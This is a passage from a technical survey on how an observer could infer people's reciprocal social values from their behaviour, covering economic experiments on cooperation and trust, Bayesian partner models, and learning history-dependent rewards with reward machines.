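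The prosocial participants' values are less clear. A later task had a rule that participants should put balls into an urn that paid half as much as another one. Prosocial participants put an average of 23.2 of their 50 balls there and selfish participants 15.3, although following the rule helped nobody. Some people may return cooperation because they think they are supposed to. A reward learner that attributed their cooperation to affection for the partner could make bad predictions in settings with a different rule.

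### Reciprocity that cannot pay

So far, reciprocating only when another round is possible has counted as evidence of calculation. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens tested this assumption with a game in which such reciprocity always loses money. Two players played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, with a 50% chance of a second and final round. Second movers again said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and defection in each round.

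Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 50 while the cooperator got 9. Mutual cooperation gave each player 37 points in one treatment and 30 in the other. Suppose the first mover cooperates in round one and, in the most favorable case for the second mover, will cooperate again only if the second mover cooperates in return.

- Returning cooperation and then defecting in round two earns $37 + \tfrac12 \times 50 = 62$ points on average.
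- Defecting from the start earns $50 + \tfrac12 \times 25 = 62.5$.

When mutual cooperation pays 30, returning cooperation earns 55 in this case, while defecting from the start still earns 62.5. No other belief about the first mover makes returning cooperation look better. A selfish second mover who can do the arithmetic should therefore always defect.

In the experiment, 142 participants played the game once and then 15 more times with random partners. In the last five games, 19% of second movers' strategies in the high-payoff treatment reciprocated in the first round and defected in the second. The share was 6% in the low-payoff treatment, where this mistake reduced payoffs more. Participants did not abandon the strategy as they gained experience.

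Random error doesn't explain this well. Given how first movers behaved, second movers would have earned more by defecting in round one and reciprocating in round two, but they did this only 3% of the time. Reuben and Suetens suggest that people may follow a habit of building a reputation that serves them well in everyday life. Another possibility is that they care about their partners a little, enough to accept a small loss in the first round but not a larger one in the last.

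An observer who infers Ana's reward by assuming that she is selfish and plans correctly cannot explain why she returns a favor when she gains nothing by it, and may add concern for her partner to the inferred reward to fit her behavior. If she is following a habit, the added concern is a mistake, and an assistant that relied on it would wrongly expect her to be kind in last rounds. The Boltzmann model cannot explain why people would choose one mistake more often than another that loses less reward.

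Habits could also affect experiments in which participants won't meet again. Cabral and colleagues warn that participants may bring rules from outside the laboratory, where people usually do meet again. If so, some of the reciprocity in one-shot games also has an instrumental origin. Still, 14% of strategies in the experiment by Reuben and Suetens were to reciprocate in both rounds, and this share was the same whether returning cooperation in the final round cost about 46 or 95 cents per dollar given. Unlike the Zurich subjects with their modest weights, people who ignore a doubling of the price seem closer to following a rule.

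### What the observer needs to see

A single last round can reveal more about a person's motives than many ordinary ones. Suppose a selfish Ana thinks Ben plays tit-for-tat and that there is a 90% chance of another round, while a reciprocal Ana puts a weight of 0.6 on the payoff of anyone who has just helped her. With $\beta = 5$ in the Boltzmann rule, the selfish Ana helps Ben in an ordinary round with probability 99.98% and the reciprocal Ana with probability 98.2%, so an observer learns almost nothing from seeing her help. In a round that she knows is the last, the probabilities are 0.7% and 98.2%, so one act of help multiplies the odds of the reciprocal explanation over the selfish one by about 147. Real people are much less predictable, but last rounds would still be the best ones to observe.

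The important fact is Ana's belief about the future. If the game stops after round ten but she didn't know it would, round ten is an ordinary round for her. A reward learner using records of real behavior would therefore need to include her expectations in the state. Sometimes there are good clues to a person's expectations, such as when an employee has handed in her notice or a customer is about to move abroad. It also helps if Ana's partner has already acted, because then she doesn't have to guess what he will do.

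A last round with Ben also has to be anonymous, ideally even to the experimenter, as in Cox and Deck's double-blind procedure. Otherwise a selfish Ana may help in order to impress somebody else. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes a more drastic option. Participants knew they were playing against a computer programmed to follow Grim, so concern for a human partner could not explain any cooperation.

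When nobody knows which round is the last, an observer can compare relationships that are more or less likely to continue. Suppose the chance of another round with Ben falls from 90% to 20%, below the threshold of one third. The selfish Ana stops helping him, while the reciprocal Ana continues for as long as he does. The observer must check that Ben is still helping, since the shorter expected future also gives him a reason to stop. A fall from 90% to only 50% would leave both versions of Ana helping, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

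These tests all rule out the selfish explanation but leave several others. The observer also needs a comparison like the one in Zurich to show that Ana is responding to Ben's conduct. Even with that comparison, she may help him in the last round because his kindness has changed how much she values his welfare, or because it has convinced her that he is the kind of person whose welfare she valued all along.

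## Constant values with changing beliefs about the partner

Ana can stop caring about Cal without any change in her values. If she has always cared about cooperative people and never about selfish ones, much as in Levine's model, her treatment of Cal depends on his record only because the record is her evidence of whether he is cooperative or selfish.

### Ana's opinion of Cal

Let $b$ be the probability that Cal is cooperative, as Ana sees it, and suppose she starts at one half. She thinks a cooperative person refuses by mistake in 10% of rounds, and a selfish person helps by mistake in 10%. After Cal refuses, Bayes' rule gives her a new belief:

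$$b' = \frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b + 0.9\,(1-b)}$$

The first refusal takes her from 0.5 to 0.1, and the second takes her from 0.1 to about 0.012.

Now let her weight on Cal's payoff equal $b$. Helping him is worth $3b - 1$ to her, so she helps when $b$ is above one third. This fixed rule reproduces all 20 of her moves. She helps Cal when they first meet and refuses him from the second round on. Ben's help raises her belief about him to 0.9 and then 0.988, so she keeps helping him.

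With these error rates, an act of help exactly cancels a refusal, so Ana only has to remember how many more times a partner has helped than refused. She helps the partner when this number is zero or more.

She is slow to forgive Cal because she assumes that people never change. Suppose she thinks instead that anyone has a 5% chance of switching type after each round. Her belief at the start of the next round then stays above 0.05, however often Cal refuses. If he helps once after ten refusals, it rises to 0.36 by the next round, which is just enough for her to help him, as tit-for-tat would. Her values stay constant throughout. She is more patient than tit-for-tat with Ben. If he refuses once after ten rounds of help, her belief falls only to 0.64, and she keeps helping unless he refuses again.

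If Ana's belief is a fixed function of what she has seen, and her concern is a fixed function of her belief, then her concern is also a fixed function of what she has seen. A history-dependent reward can have the same form, so an observer can't in general use records of who helped whom to distinguish the two accounts. The records can still rule out particular versions of either account, such as a reward that depends only on the last move.

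The difference appears when Ana learns about Cal from something other than his refusals. If she refuses him because of a false belief, correcting it will change what she does, but if his refusals have changed what she values, she has made no mistake to correct.

### Inferring what a partner values

The simple learner above treats every refusal as a sign of selfishness, even when Cal refuses because she has been refusing him. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that avoids this mistake. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and its utility is

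$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \ne i} B_{ij}\,R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is another player's, and $B_{ij}$ is the agent's belief that player $j$ has this same utility function. The agent cares about others to the extent that it believes they care about others in the same conditional way. It picks the action with the highest utility in the current game and doesn't plan ahead, so it never helps others in order to benefit later.

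In the basic version, the agent considers three types of player. Selfish players value only their own payoff, altruists value everyone's payoff as much as their own, and reciprocators are like the agent itself. The agent starts by giving a stranger a 0.5 probability of being a reciprocator and a 0.25 probability of being each of the other types. After each move, it calculates how likely each type would have been to make that move, allowing for slips and for what the player probably believed about the recipient.

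Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a turn-taking game that has the same payoffs as Ana and Cal's. If Cal refuses Ana without provocation, he is probably selfish. If he refuses after she has refused him, he may be selfish or a reciprocator with a low opinion of her. If he helps after she has refused him, he is probably an altruist. Once Ana starts refusing Cal, a reciprocator in his place would refuse too. His ten refusals are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, and she learns little from the later ones.

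To judge Cal's move, Ana needs to know what he believes about her, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Modeling each level separately quickly takes too much computation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead model one set of beliefs, those an outsider would form from the events both players have observed.

Oddly, under this utility function, an agent that became certain Ben was an altruist would put no weight on his payoff and would refuse to help him, since he isn't a reciprocator. This seldom matters while everybody is helping, because altruists and reciprocators then behave alike. After many rounds of help from Ben, the agent has ruled out that he is selfish but still thinks he is twice as likely to be a reciprocator as an altruist. It therefore gives his payoff a weight of about two thirds, which is enough for it to keep helping him. Still, I doubt that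 many people stop caring about a friend when they learn that the friend is kind to everyone, so this part of the model seems to describe human values poorly.

### Tests against tit-for-tat and other strategies

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where players occasionally copy the type of a high earner. In the first simulations, ten players of the three types played games that never repeated exactly. In each game, one player could give up a randomly drawn amount so that another player gained a larger one, or do nothing, and the number of options varied. With a slip rate of 2.5%, selfish players did best when pairs met for fewer than three games, and reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for three or more. With nine games per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until the slip rate reached about 30%.

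Reciprocators also did well when players met only once but could watch each other. They were more sensitive to perception errors, and selfish players took over when about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

Tit-for-tat could not take part in these games, because it needs one move labeled "cooperate" and another labeled "defect". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma as well, with populations of 100. The reciprocator's rivals included:

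- players who always cooperate or always defect
- tit-for-tat, and a generous version that cooperates after 66% of defections
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one
- Forgiver, which answers a betrayal with one defection and then cooperates again
- a strategy designed to extort its partners

Without the reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver when they took turns. Constant defection replaced both when games were short, benefits were low or the slip rate exceeded about 10%. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the reciprocator, it became the most common type under nearly all the conditions they tried, and it still beat the others at two to three times that slip rate.

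Unlike tit-for-tat, which retaliates after every defection, the reciprocator judges each defection in light of the partner's past moves. This gives it an advantage because it can keep cooperating after a defection by a partner whose record suggests it is cooperative. It is less forgiving early on, when a single defection can convince it that the partner is uncooperative.

The agent also had an advantage that real people lack, because its initial beliefs gave some probability to every type in the tournament, so it never faced a type it considered impossible. Since all the players were simulated, the results show that values like these could survive competition, but not that people have them. To fit the model to Ana, an observer would need to learn her utility function, her starting beliefs, the slip rate she assumes and the types she considers possible.

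### Confidence in a belief

Two people with the same values and the same opinion of a partner may act differently if one of them is more confident in that opinion. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, model this confidence separately for each partner. They use active inference, a framework that derives both perception and choice from minimizing a quantity called free energy.

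The simulated agent plays a trust game with four partners. Each round it has 10 units and can invest up to 5 in a partner. Investing $a$ leaves it with $10 + 0.5a$ if the partner cooperates and $10 - a$ if not. The agent keeps separate beliefs about each partner's type (cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter or random) and current stance toward the agent (trusting, neutral or hostile). It values only its own payoffs, so it is a kind of selfish planner.

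After each response, the agent's confidence in its model of that partner changes in proportion to $\log(p/0.5)$, where $p is the probability the agent had given to that response. Confidence rises when the partner does what the agent expected, so the agent can become as confident about a reliable defector as about a reliable cooperator.

In the simulations, this confidence made the agent commit more firmly to its preferred plans. The agent earned 2,003 units on average, against 1,967 for a version that tracked confidence without acting on it, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Shah and Pashea also made one partner turn hostile at round 31 and found that confidence built up earlier could still affect the agent's choices afterward.

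For reward inference, confidence acts like a separate $\beta$ for each partner. Suppose Ana weights Ben's payoff and a newcomer's at 0.4 each, with $\beta = 15$ for Ben, whom she knows well, and $\beta = 5$ for the newcomer. She helps Ben 95% of the time and the newcomer 73%. An observer who assumes $\beta = 5$ for both will infer a weight of 0.53 for Ben, wrongly attributing the effect of her confidence to greater affection for him.

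### Watching someone who is still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the person already knows how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning how. The learner sees the rewards of her actions, while the observer sees only the actions and has to estimate the rewards as the learner acts.

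The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time. The observer can guess that her most recent action in each situation was the best one. With a single situation and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own.

But no method is guaranteed to recover how strong the learner's preferences are. In the proof, a learner always takes the same action. She has no regret whether she values that action above all the others or values them all equally. Any estimate is substantially wrong in at least one of these cases, and more data doesn't help. Similarly, if each round is taken by itself, Ana's help for Ben shows only that her weight on his payoff is above one third. Weights of 0.4 and 0.9 fit equally well.

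The second type of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually approach the truth. Her less favored actions now carry information, since she takes bad options less often than mediocre ones. With two actions and a known $\beta$, the observer can count how often she takes each and solve the Boltzmann formula backward:

$$R(\text{help}) - R(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\text{times she helped}}{\text{times she refused}}$$

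If Ana helps Cal once in ten rounds and $\beta = 5$, the difference is −0.44, which means a weight of about 0.19. If she then refuses him for another 90 rounds, the estimate falls to about 0.03 as her early optimism has less influence on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks toward zero if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough. The bound applies only once she has tried every action, and it is weak when she takes some of them very rarely. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can always predict this learner's choice probabilities or her best action well.

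Neither model includes a partner, and both assume that the learner eventually reaches correct beliefs. Someone learning about a partner may never do so. The selfish Ana, for instance, never finds out that Ben would help her even if she didn't help him. An observer who trusted her latest action would conclude that helping him was best for her. A bad opinion of a partner can also last indefinitely. In the usual trust game, an investor who sends nothing gives the trustee nothing to return, so learns nothing that could change her mind.

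### When bad treatment changes the player

In the models described so far, bad treatment changes only what a player believes about the partner. Hula, Vilares and colleagues started from a model of this kind and found that it did not capture sudden breakdowns in cooperation (*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, 2018).

They analyzed 93 pairs of people who played ten rounds of a trust game with the same basic rules as Johnsen and Kvaløy's, except that only the investor started each round with money, 20 units. All the investors were healthy, while 55 of the trustees had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, which often involves sudden ruptures in relationships.

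In the original model, each player has a fixed level of guilt, which is how much they dislike earning more than the other player. Players don't know each other's guilt and infer it from behavior. One investor in the data twice sent nothing in the round after a poor return. Even with parameters fitted to this investor, the simulated investor sent nothing in those two rounds in only 11% and 13.5% of runs.

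Hula and colleagues added risk aversion and irritation to the model. Risk aversion changes how much investors value the money they keep compared with the money they get back. When a partner's move is worse than expected, the player moves some or all of the way into an irritated state, and a better-than-expected move brings them back. An irritated player has no guilt, doesn't plan ahead and ignores everything they have learned about the partner. With both additions, the model sent nothing at the same two points in 43% and 53% of runs.

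The table shows the average negative log-likelihood of a player's ten choices. Lower is better, and random guessing among the model's five options would score 16.1.

| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updating with fixed guilt | 12.96 | 11.37 |
| With risk aversion added | 9.68 | 9.5 |
| With irritation added as well | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Irritation improved the fit for both roles, but for investors the gain from risk aversion was more than twice as large. The full model also uses seven parameters to explain ten choices, which Hula and colleagues call "uncomfortable". It still scores better on their version of the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, at 20.05 against 21.68 for investors and 18.5 against 21.4 for trustees. But their correction for small samples reduces the penalty to about 0.46 per parameter. With the usual penalty of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3,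 the full model scores worse, at 32.9 against 30.9 for investors and 31.3 against 30.5 for trustees. A likelihood ratio test favors irritation in both roles, much more strongly for trustees. The evidence for an irritated state is suggestive, particularly for trustees, but it depends on how heavily one penalizes complexity.

Even if the model with irritation fit decisively better, that would not show that bad treatment had changed anyone's values. Irritation removes guilt, planning and beliefs at once, so the loss of any of them could explain the better fit. The original model also assumes that a partner's guilt never changes. A player who thought it could change would react more sharply to a single bad return, as Ana does when she allows for a 5% chance of switching.

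Some investors may also send little because they are risk-averse and prefer money in hand, whatever they think of the trustee. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) fitted the full model to 784 people aged 14 to 25, who played as investors against a computer they believed was a person. The model's parameters together explained 69% of the variation in total investment, and risk aversion alone explained 49%.

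### Telling changed beliefs from changed values

To separate the two explanations, an observer needs events that change how a partner treats Ana without changing what she knows about him, or the reverse. The table compares an Ana who updates her beliefs with one whose reward depends on how her partner's last move affected her.

| Event | Her beliefs change | Her reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has always helped, and a machine error turns his next attempt into a refusal | She keeps helping | She refuses in the next round |
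| Ana learns that all ten of Cal's refusals were machine errors | She helps him at once | She refuses until he helps |
| Ana is already certain what Ben is like, and he refuses on purpose | She keeps helping | She refuses in the next round |

The first two events have a weakness, because Ana's reward could depend on what her partner meant to do, and she would then forgive accidents without changing her opinion of anyone. The third event avoids this problem because Bayes' rule leaves a belief of 1 at 1 whatever Ben does. If she refuses him, a lower opinion of his character can't be the reason. Nobody is ever quite certain about another person, but an experimenter could bring Ana close by showing her hundreds of Ben's earlier moves.

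In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw both the move their partner chose and the move that was carried out. When the two differed, players' next moves matched their partner's choice 82% of the time, so most people's rewards don't depend only on outcomes. However, about 15% of players punished accidental defections when the benefits of cooperation were low.

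This doesn't establish that the other players were judging character. In a repeated game, responding to intentions and ignoring accidents supports the most profitable cooperation, so selfish players have a reason to do it too. People pay more attention to outcomes when they won't interact again. Rand and colleagues cite one-shot games by Charness and Levine in which 59% of people rewarded a well-meant choice that turned out well, but only 28% rewarded the same kind of choice when it turned out badly.

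Outside the laboratory, Ana often has only Cal's word that a refusal was an accident. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players in a similar game announce what they had meant to do. Most messages were honest, though most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when those returns were low.

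*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) compares people's opinion of a partner with their treatment of that partner. One player, the roller, divided $4 by choosing one of two dice. The fair die gave an even split two thirds of the time and otherwise gave the roller everything, and the selfish die reversed these odds. A second player knew which die the roller had chosen and said how they would respond to each possible result. In one condition, the second player could add or subtract up to $2 from the roller's earnings at no cost to themselves. In the other, they could keep the same roller for another round or switch to a new one.

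Once the second player knows which die the roller chose, the result of the roll gives no more information about the roller, so a second player acting only on their opinion of the roller should ignore the result.

| Second player's options | Responded to the choice of die | Responded to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punish the roller | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Keep or replace the roller | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

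People choosing a partner mostly ignored luck, as belief updating predicts. Those rewarding or punishing responded to luck as often as to the roller's choice, which a changed opinion can't explain. The samples were small, and the difference in responses to luck was significant only after Martin and Cushman either excluded people who always responded the same way or added hypothetical answers from the rollers.

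Dislike of inequality could explain part of the response to luck, since an unlucky roll leaves one player with $4 and the other with nothing, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used an earlier version of the game, with three dice, that also separated intentions from results. According to Martin and Cushman, players in that experiment punished bad results more when the roller had some control over the outcome than when the roller had none, apart from any effect of the roller's intentions.

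An observer may therefore learn more about Ana's opinion of Cal from whether she chooses to play with him again than from how she treats him when she can't choose her partner. If she punishes him for an accident and then picks him as her partner, her opinion of him probably hasn't changed, and the punishment needs another explanation.

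## Learning rewards that depend on history

If an observer concludes that bad treatment really changes how much Ana values a partner's welfare, the observer still has to represent that change in a form that an algorithm can learn from her behavior. For tit-for-tat, adding the partner's last move to the state was enough. Other people hold grudges for longer, or want two kind acts before they forgive, and the state can't contain everything that has ever happened. A reward machine instead stores a short summary of the past and updates it after every event.

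### A reward machine for Ana

A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting point, and a list of labels for the events that matter. For each node $u$ and label $\ell$, $\tau(u,\ell)$ gives the next node and $r(u,\ell)$ gives the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. The robot earns 1 for entering the office if it has already been to the coffee machine and nothing if it hasn't, so its position alone doesn't determine the reward. A reward machine with one node for "no coffee yet" and another for "carrying coffee" records whether the robot has made that earlier visit.

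To use the machine, the observer pairs every state of the world $s$ with every node $u$. If $L(s')$ is the label of the next state, the pair changes according to

$$P'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\tau(u,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the reward is $r(u,L(s'))$. The world moves as it did before, and the node follows by a fixed rule. This combination is the product of the decision process and the machine. In the product, both the reward and the next pair depend only on the present pair, the action and chance. The reward is therefore Markov again, and ordinary algorithms work on it.

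Ana's machine needs two nodes, "good terms" and "bad terms". She starts on good terms with everybody. Her weight on the partner's payoff is 0.6 on good terms and 0 on bad terms. Only the partner's move determines the next node. The labels are the four possible results of a round.

| Result of the round | Ana's reward on good terms | Ana's reward on bad terms | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 3.2 | 2 | Good terms |
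| Only Ana helps | 0.8 | −1 | Bad terms |
| Only the partner helps | 2.4 | 3 | Good terms |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | Bad terms |

As before, helping is worthwhile for her only when she and her partner are on good terms. Suppose she meets a new partner who helps once, refuses twice and then helps twice.

| Round | Node at the start | Ana | Partner | Her reward | Node at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
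| 1 | Good terms | Helps | Helps | 3.2 | Good terms |
| 2 | Good terms | Helps | Refuses | 0.8 | Bad terms |
| 3 | Bad terms | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | Bad terms |
| 4 | Bad terms | Refuses | Helps | 3 | Good terms |
| 5 | Good terms | Helps | Helps | 3.2 | Good terms |

In round 4, Ana takes her partner's help without giving any and gets 3. If they were on good terms, the same result would be worth only 2.4 to her, because she would mind her partner's loss.

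The same machine works for all her partners, as long as the observer tracks a separate node for each. With different labels, the machine would model something else. For example, it would model reputation if the labels recorded how a partner had treated third parties.

### Inferring the machine from behavior

Learning such a machine is much easier when the learner can see the rewards. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) presents a method that looks for conflicts, where the same state, action and next state produced two different rewards, and adds nodes to the machine until no conflicts remain. But Ana's observer sees only her actions and cannot see that a round was worth 2.4 to her.

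*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents an early method for this harder problem. Ordinary IRL works from state-action pairs, while this method uses triples $(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels the person had seen before acting. One triple for Ana might be "a round with Cal; he has refused twice, then helped; she helps".

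The method then scores candidate machines. It runs each label sequence through the candidate to find the node that the person would have been in. Every triple thereby becomes an ordinary state and action in that candidate's product, and the Boltzmann rule gives the probability of the data:

$$P(\mathcal D\mid R)\;\propto\;\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\alpha\,Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a)\big)}$$

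Here $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $Q$ is the long-run reward under the candidate machine $R$. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

On Ana's first 20 moves, taking each round by itself at $\beta=5$, the two-node machine has a log-likelihood of about −0.26, compared with −13.8 for the best model with a single weight. Her record is therefore about 730,000 times more probable under the machine than under that model.

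Bayesian IRL often averages over many plausible rewards, but it isn't clear what the average of two machines would be. Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine instead, using simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine $R_1$. It proposes a new one, $R_2$, by giving each arrow and each reward a small chance of changing to a random value, and moves to it with probability

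$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid R_2)}{P(\mathcal D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

At a high temperature $T$, the search often accepts a worse machine, which helps it escape from dead ends. It does so less often as $T$ falls. In early experiments, the researchers changed one entry at a time, and the search got stuck because a better machine often differed in several entries. They left the prior outside the exponent $1/T$ because, with $\alpha$ set to 50, differences in likelihood are so extreme that the prior would otherwise have no influence. The prior favors rewards of zero and arrows that lead back to the same node.

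They tested the method on three simulated gridworlds. In the first, an agent has to reach a charging station while avoiding lava, and has to dry off first if it gets wet. The second is the coffee task. In the third, one machine makes weak coffee, worth 1, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2. For each task, they ran the search three times, kept the best reward machine and used it to train a new agent.

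| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Machines sampled per search | Expert's average reward | New agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two strengths of coffee | 4 | 300 of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent could beat the expert because it didn't make the expert's random mistakes. These scores measure how well an agent using the learned machine does in the same gridworld, which is a weaker test than checking whether the machine is the true one.

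The method also needs the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values in advance. In Ana's case, the number of nodes largely determines which patterns of reciprocity the method can find. One node allows no memory. Two are enough to represent tit-for-tat, but representing a person who forgives only after two kind acts in a row takes three.

### The number of possible machines

A machine with $n$ nodes and $m$ labels has $nm$ arrows, and each arrow needs a destination and a reward. If there are $G$ possible reward values, the number of machines is

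$$n^{nm}\cdot G^{nm}$$

With two nodes, four labels and three reward values, there are about 1.7 million possible machines. A third node raises this to about $2.8\times10^{11}$. Ana's machine uses seven reward values, so even with two nodes the observer would be choosing among about 1.5 billion candidates. Topper and colleagues discard redundant machines with nodes that nothing leads to, but for two nodes and four labels that removes only one in sixteen.

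A search that samples a few thousand machines therefore covers very little of the space and is not guaranteed to find the best one in that time. Checking every machine is even less practical. Topper and colleagues considered comparing their method with an older one that has to work out how every pair of candidates is related. Its inventors had used it on 930 candidates, but millions of candidates would form trillions of pairs, and the comparison would have taken weeks or months.

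The economists' models can make the search manageable. Suppose the observer assumes that Ana's reward is her own payoff plus a weight times her partner's, that the weight in each node is 0, 0.3 or 0.6, and that only the partner's move can change the node. Two nodes then allow $2^4\cdot3^2=144$ machines and three nodes allow 19,683, few enough for a computer to score every one. However, the observer will never discover a form of reciprocity that the formula leaves out, such as the graded punishment that Nicklisch and Wolff found.

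### What more data can settle

A search can fail because there are too many machines, or because several machines fit the data equally well. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study only the second problem. They assume the observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state after every sequence of labels up to some length. The observer does not see the rewards or the nodes.

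If a person acts differently in the same state after two different sequences, those sequences must have led to different nodes. Each such pair rules out any machine in which both sequences lead to the same node. The algorithm uses a logic solver to search for a machine consistent with all the pairs, trying one node, then two, and so on until it finds one. A standard IRL method then finds rewards for that machine.

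For Ana, labeling each round by the partner's move is enough. She helps at a first meeting and after help, and refuses after a refusal, so one node can't account for her behavior. With two nodes, a refusal must move her from good terms to bad, and help must keep her on good terms. She still refuses after a second refusal, so a refusal must keep her on bad terms. If the partner refuses and then helps, she helps again, so help must move her from bad terms to good. Sequences of two rounds therefore determine all four arrows.

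Her original record determines only three of the arrows. It doesn't show whether help turns bad terms back into good ones, so it still can't distinguish tit-for-tat from Grim, which never forgives.

Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer never needs sequences longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. When the true machine and a rival run side by side, there are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of a state and a node from each machine, so any longer sequence must repeat a combination. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination, so if any sequence distinguishes the two machines, one within the bound does too.

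The bound is often larger than necessary. In one example, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The bound is $16\times4^2=256$ steps, but sequences of six steps were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

The theorem guarantees a machine that would produce the same behavior in the same environment, which may not be the true machine. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives a small reward and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer can't distinguish lasting success from lasting failure. More than 1,000 machine structures with up to four nodes fit its behavior. The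 smallest has three nodes, one fewer than the true machine, so choosing the simplest machine would have given the wrong answer.

Shehab and colleagues leave the case of finite data for later work. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that with finite data, an observer's remaining doubt may not shrink at all as the record grows. They study environments whose responses to an agent's actions depend on history through a finite set of hidden states. To apply their result here, we can treat Ana as the environment and her partners' moves as the actions.

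Let two candidate models have prior weights $w$ and $w'$, and let $L(h)$ and $L'(h)$ be the probabilities they give to Ana's responses in a history $h$. If the two are equal for every history that her partners can produce, then

$$\frac{w\,L(h)}{w'\,L'(h)}=\frac{w}{w'}$$

and the observer's odds stay where they started, however much data comes in. Ben keeps Ana on good terms and Cal keeps her on bad terms, so between them they take her through both nodes. Even so, a million more rounds with a Ben who always helps and a Cal who never does would not change the odds between the forgiving Ana and the unforgiving one. Murjani and Patel prove the same point with a maze in which the agent reaches every hidden state but never takes the one action that would reveal it. They add that, from inside a single run, odds that can never move look exactly like slow learning.

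Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm, PEC, that checks for this problem. It runs the two candidates side by side from the start, following only events that the current policy can produce, and searches for a point where their predictions differ. If it finds none, no amount of data from that policy will separate them. If the search also includes other actions, PEC returns an experiment that would separate them. For Ana, this experiment takes three rounds, in which a partner refuses, then helps, and the observer watches what she does next. PEC agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried, and it took 4.65 seconds on a pair with about a million combined states.

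Someone who plans the experiment one step at a time might never start it. If Ben refuses once, both versions of Ana refuse him in the next round, so the observer seems to learn nothing from his refusal. In all four of Murjani and Patel's test environments, the expected information from the first step was exactly zero. Planning one step ahead succeeded in only two of them, while planning far enough ahead succeeded in all four.

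PEC requires the two candidates to be specified in advance. Murjani and Patel leave open whether a record singles out one machine from among millions.

### Events that the observer gets wrong

So far, the observer has known which events matter and recorded them correctly. Parac and colleagues point out that sensors make mistakes, and that mislabeled events lead to learning the wrong machine. For example, the log may have missed Cal's help or recorded help that never reached Ana. The paper's method gives each event a probability and favors machines that explain the histories with the most certain labels. It did about as well as methods that started with a machine designed by hand. However, it learns by acting in the environment and from a signal that shows whether it has completed the task, and an observer of Ana gets no such signal.

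The right labels may also be unclear. Ana might respond to whether Cal helped, how much he gave up to help, or whether he had any choice. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labels together with the machine, using only the sequence of states and the probabilities of the agent's actions. The same limit on the length of sequences applies. Their learner can also query longer versions of particular sequences, so it doesn't need all of them. Their examples are gridworlds, but the idea would suit reciprocity well, because researchers disagree about which features of a partner's conduct people respond to.

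### Summaries that a network learns

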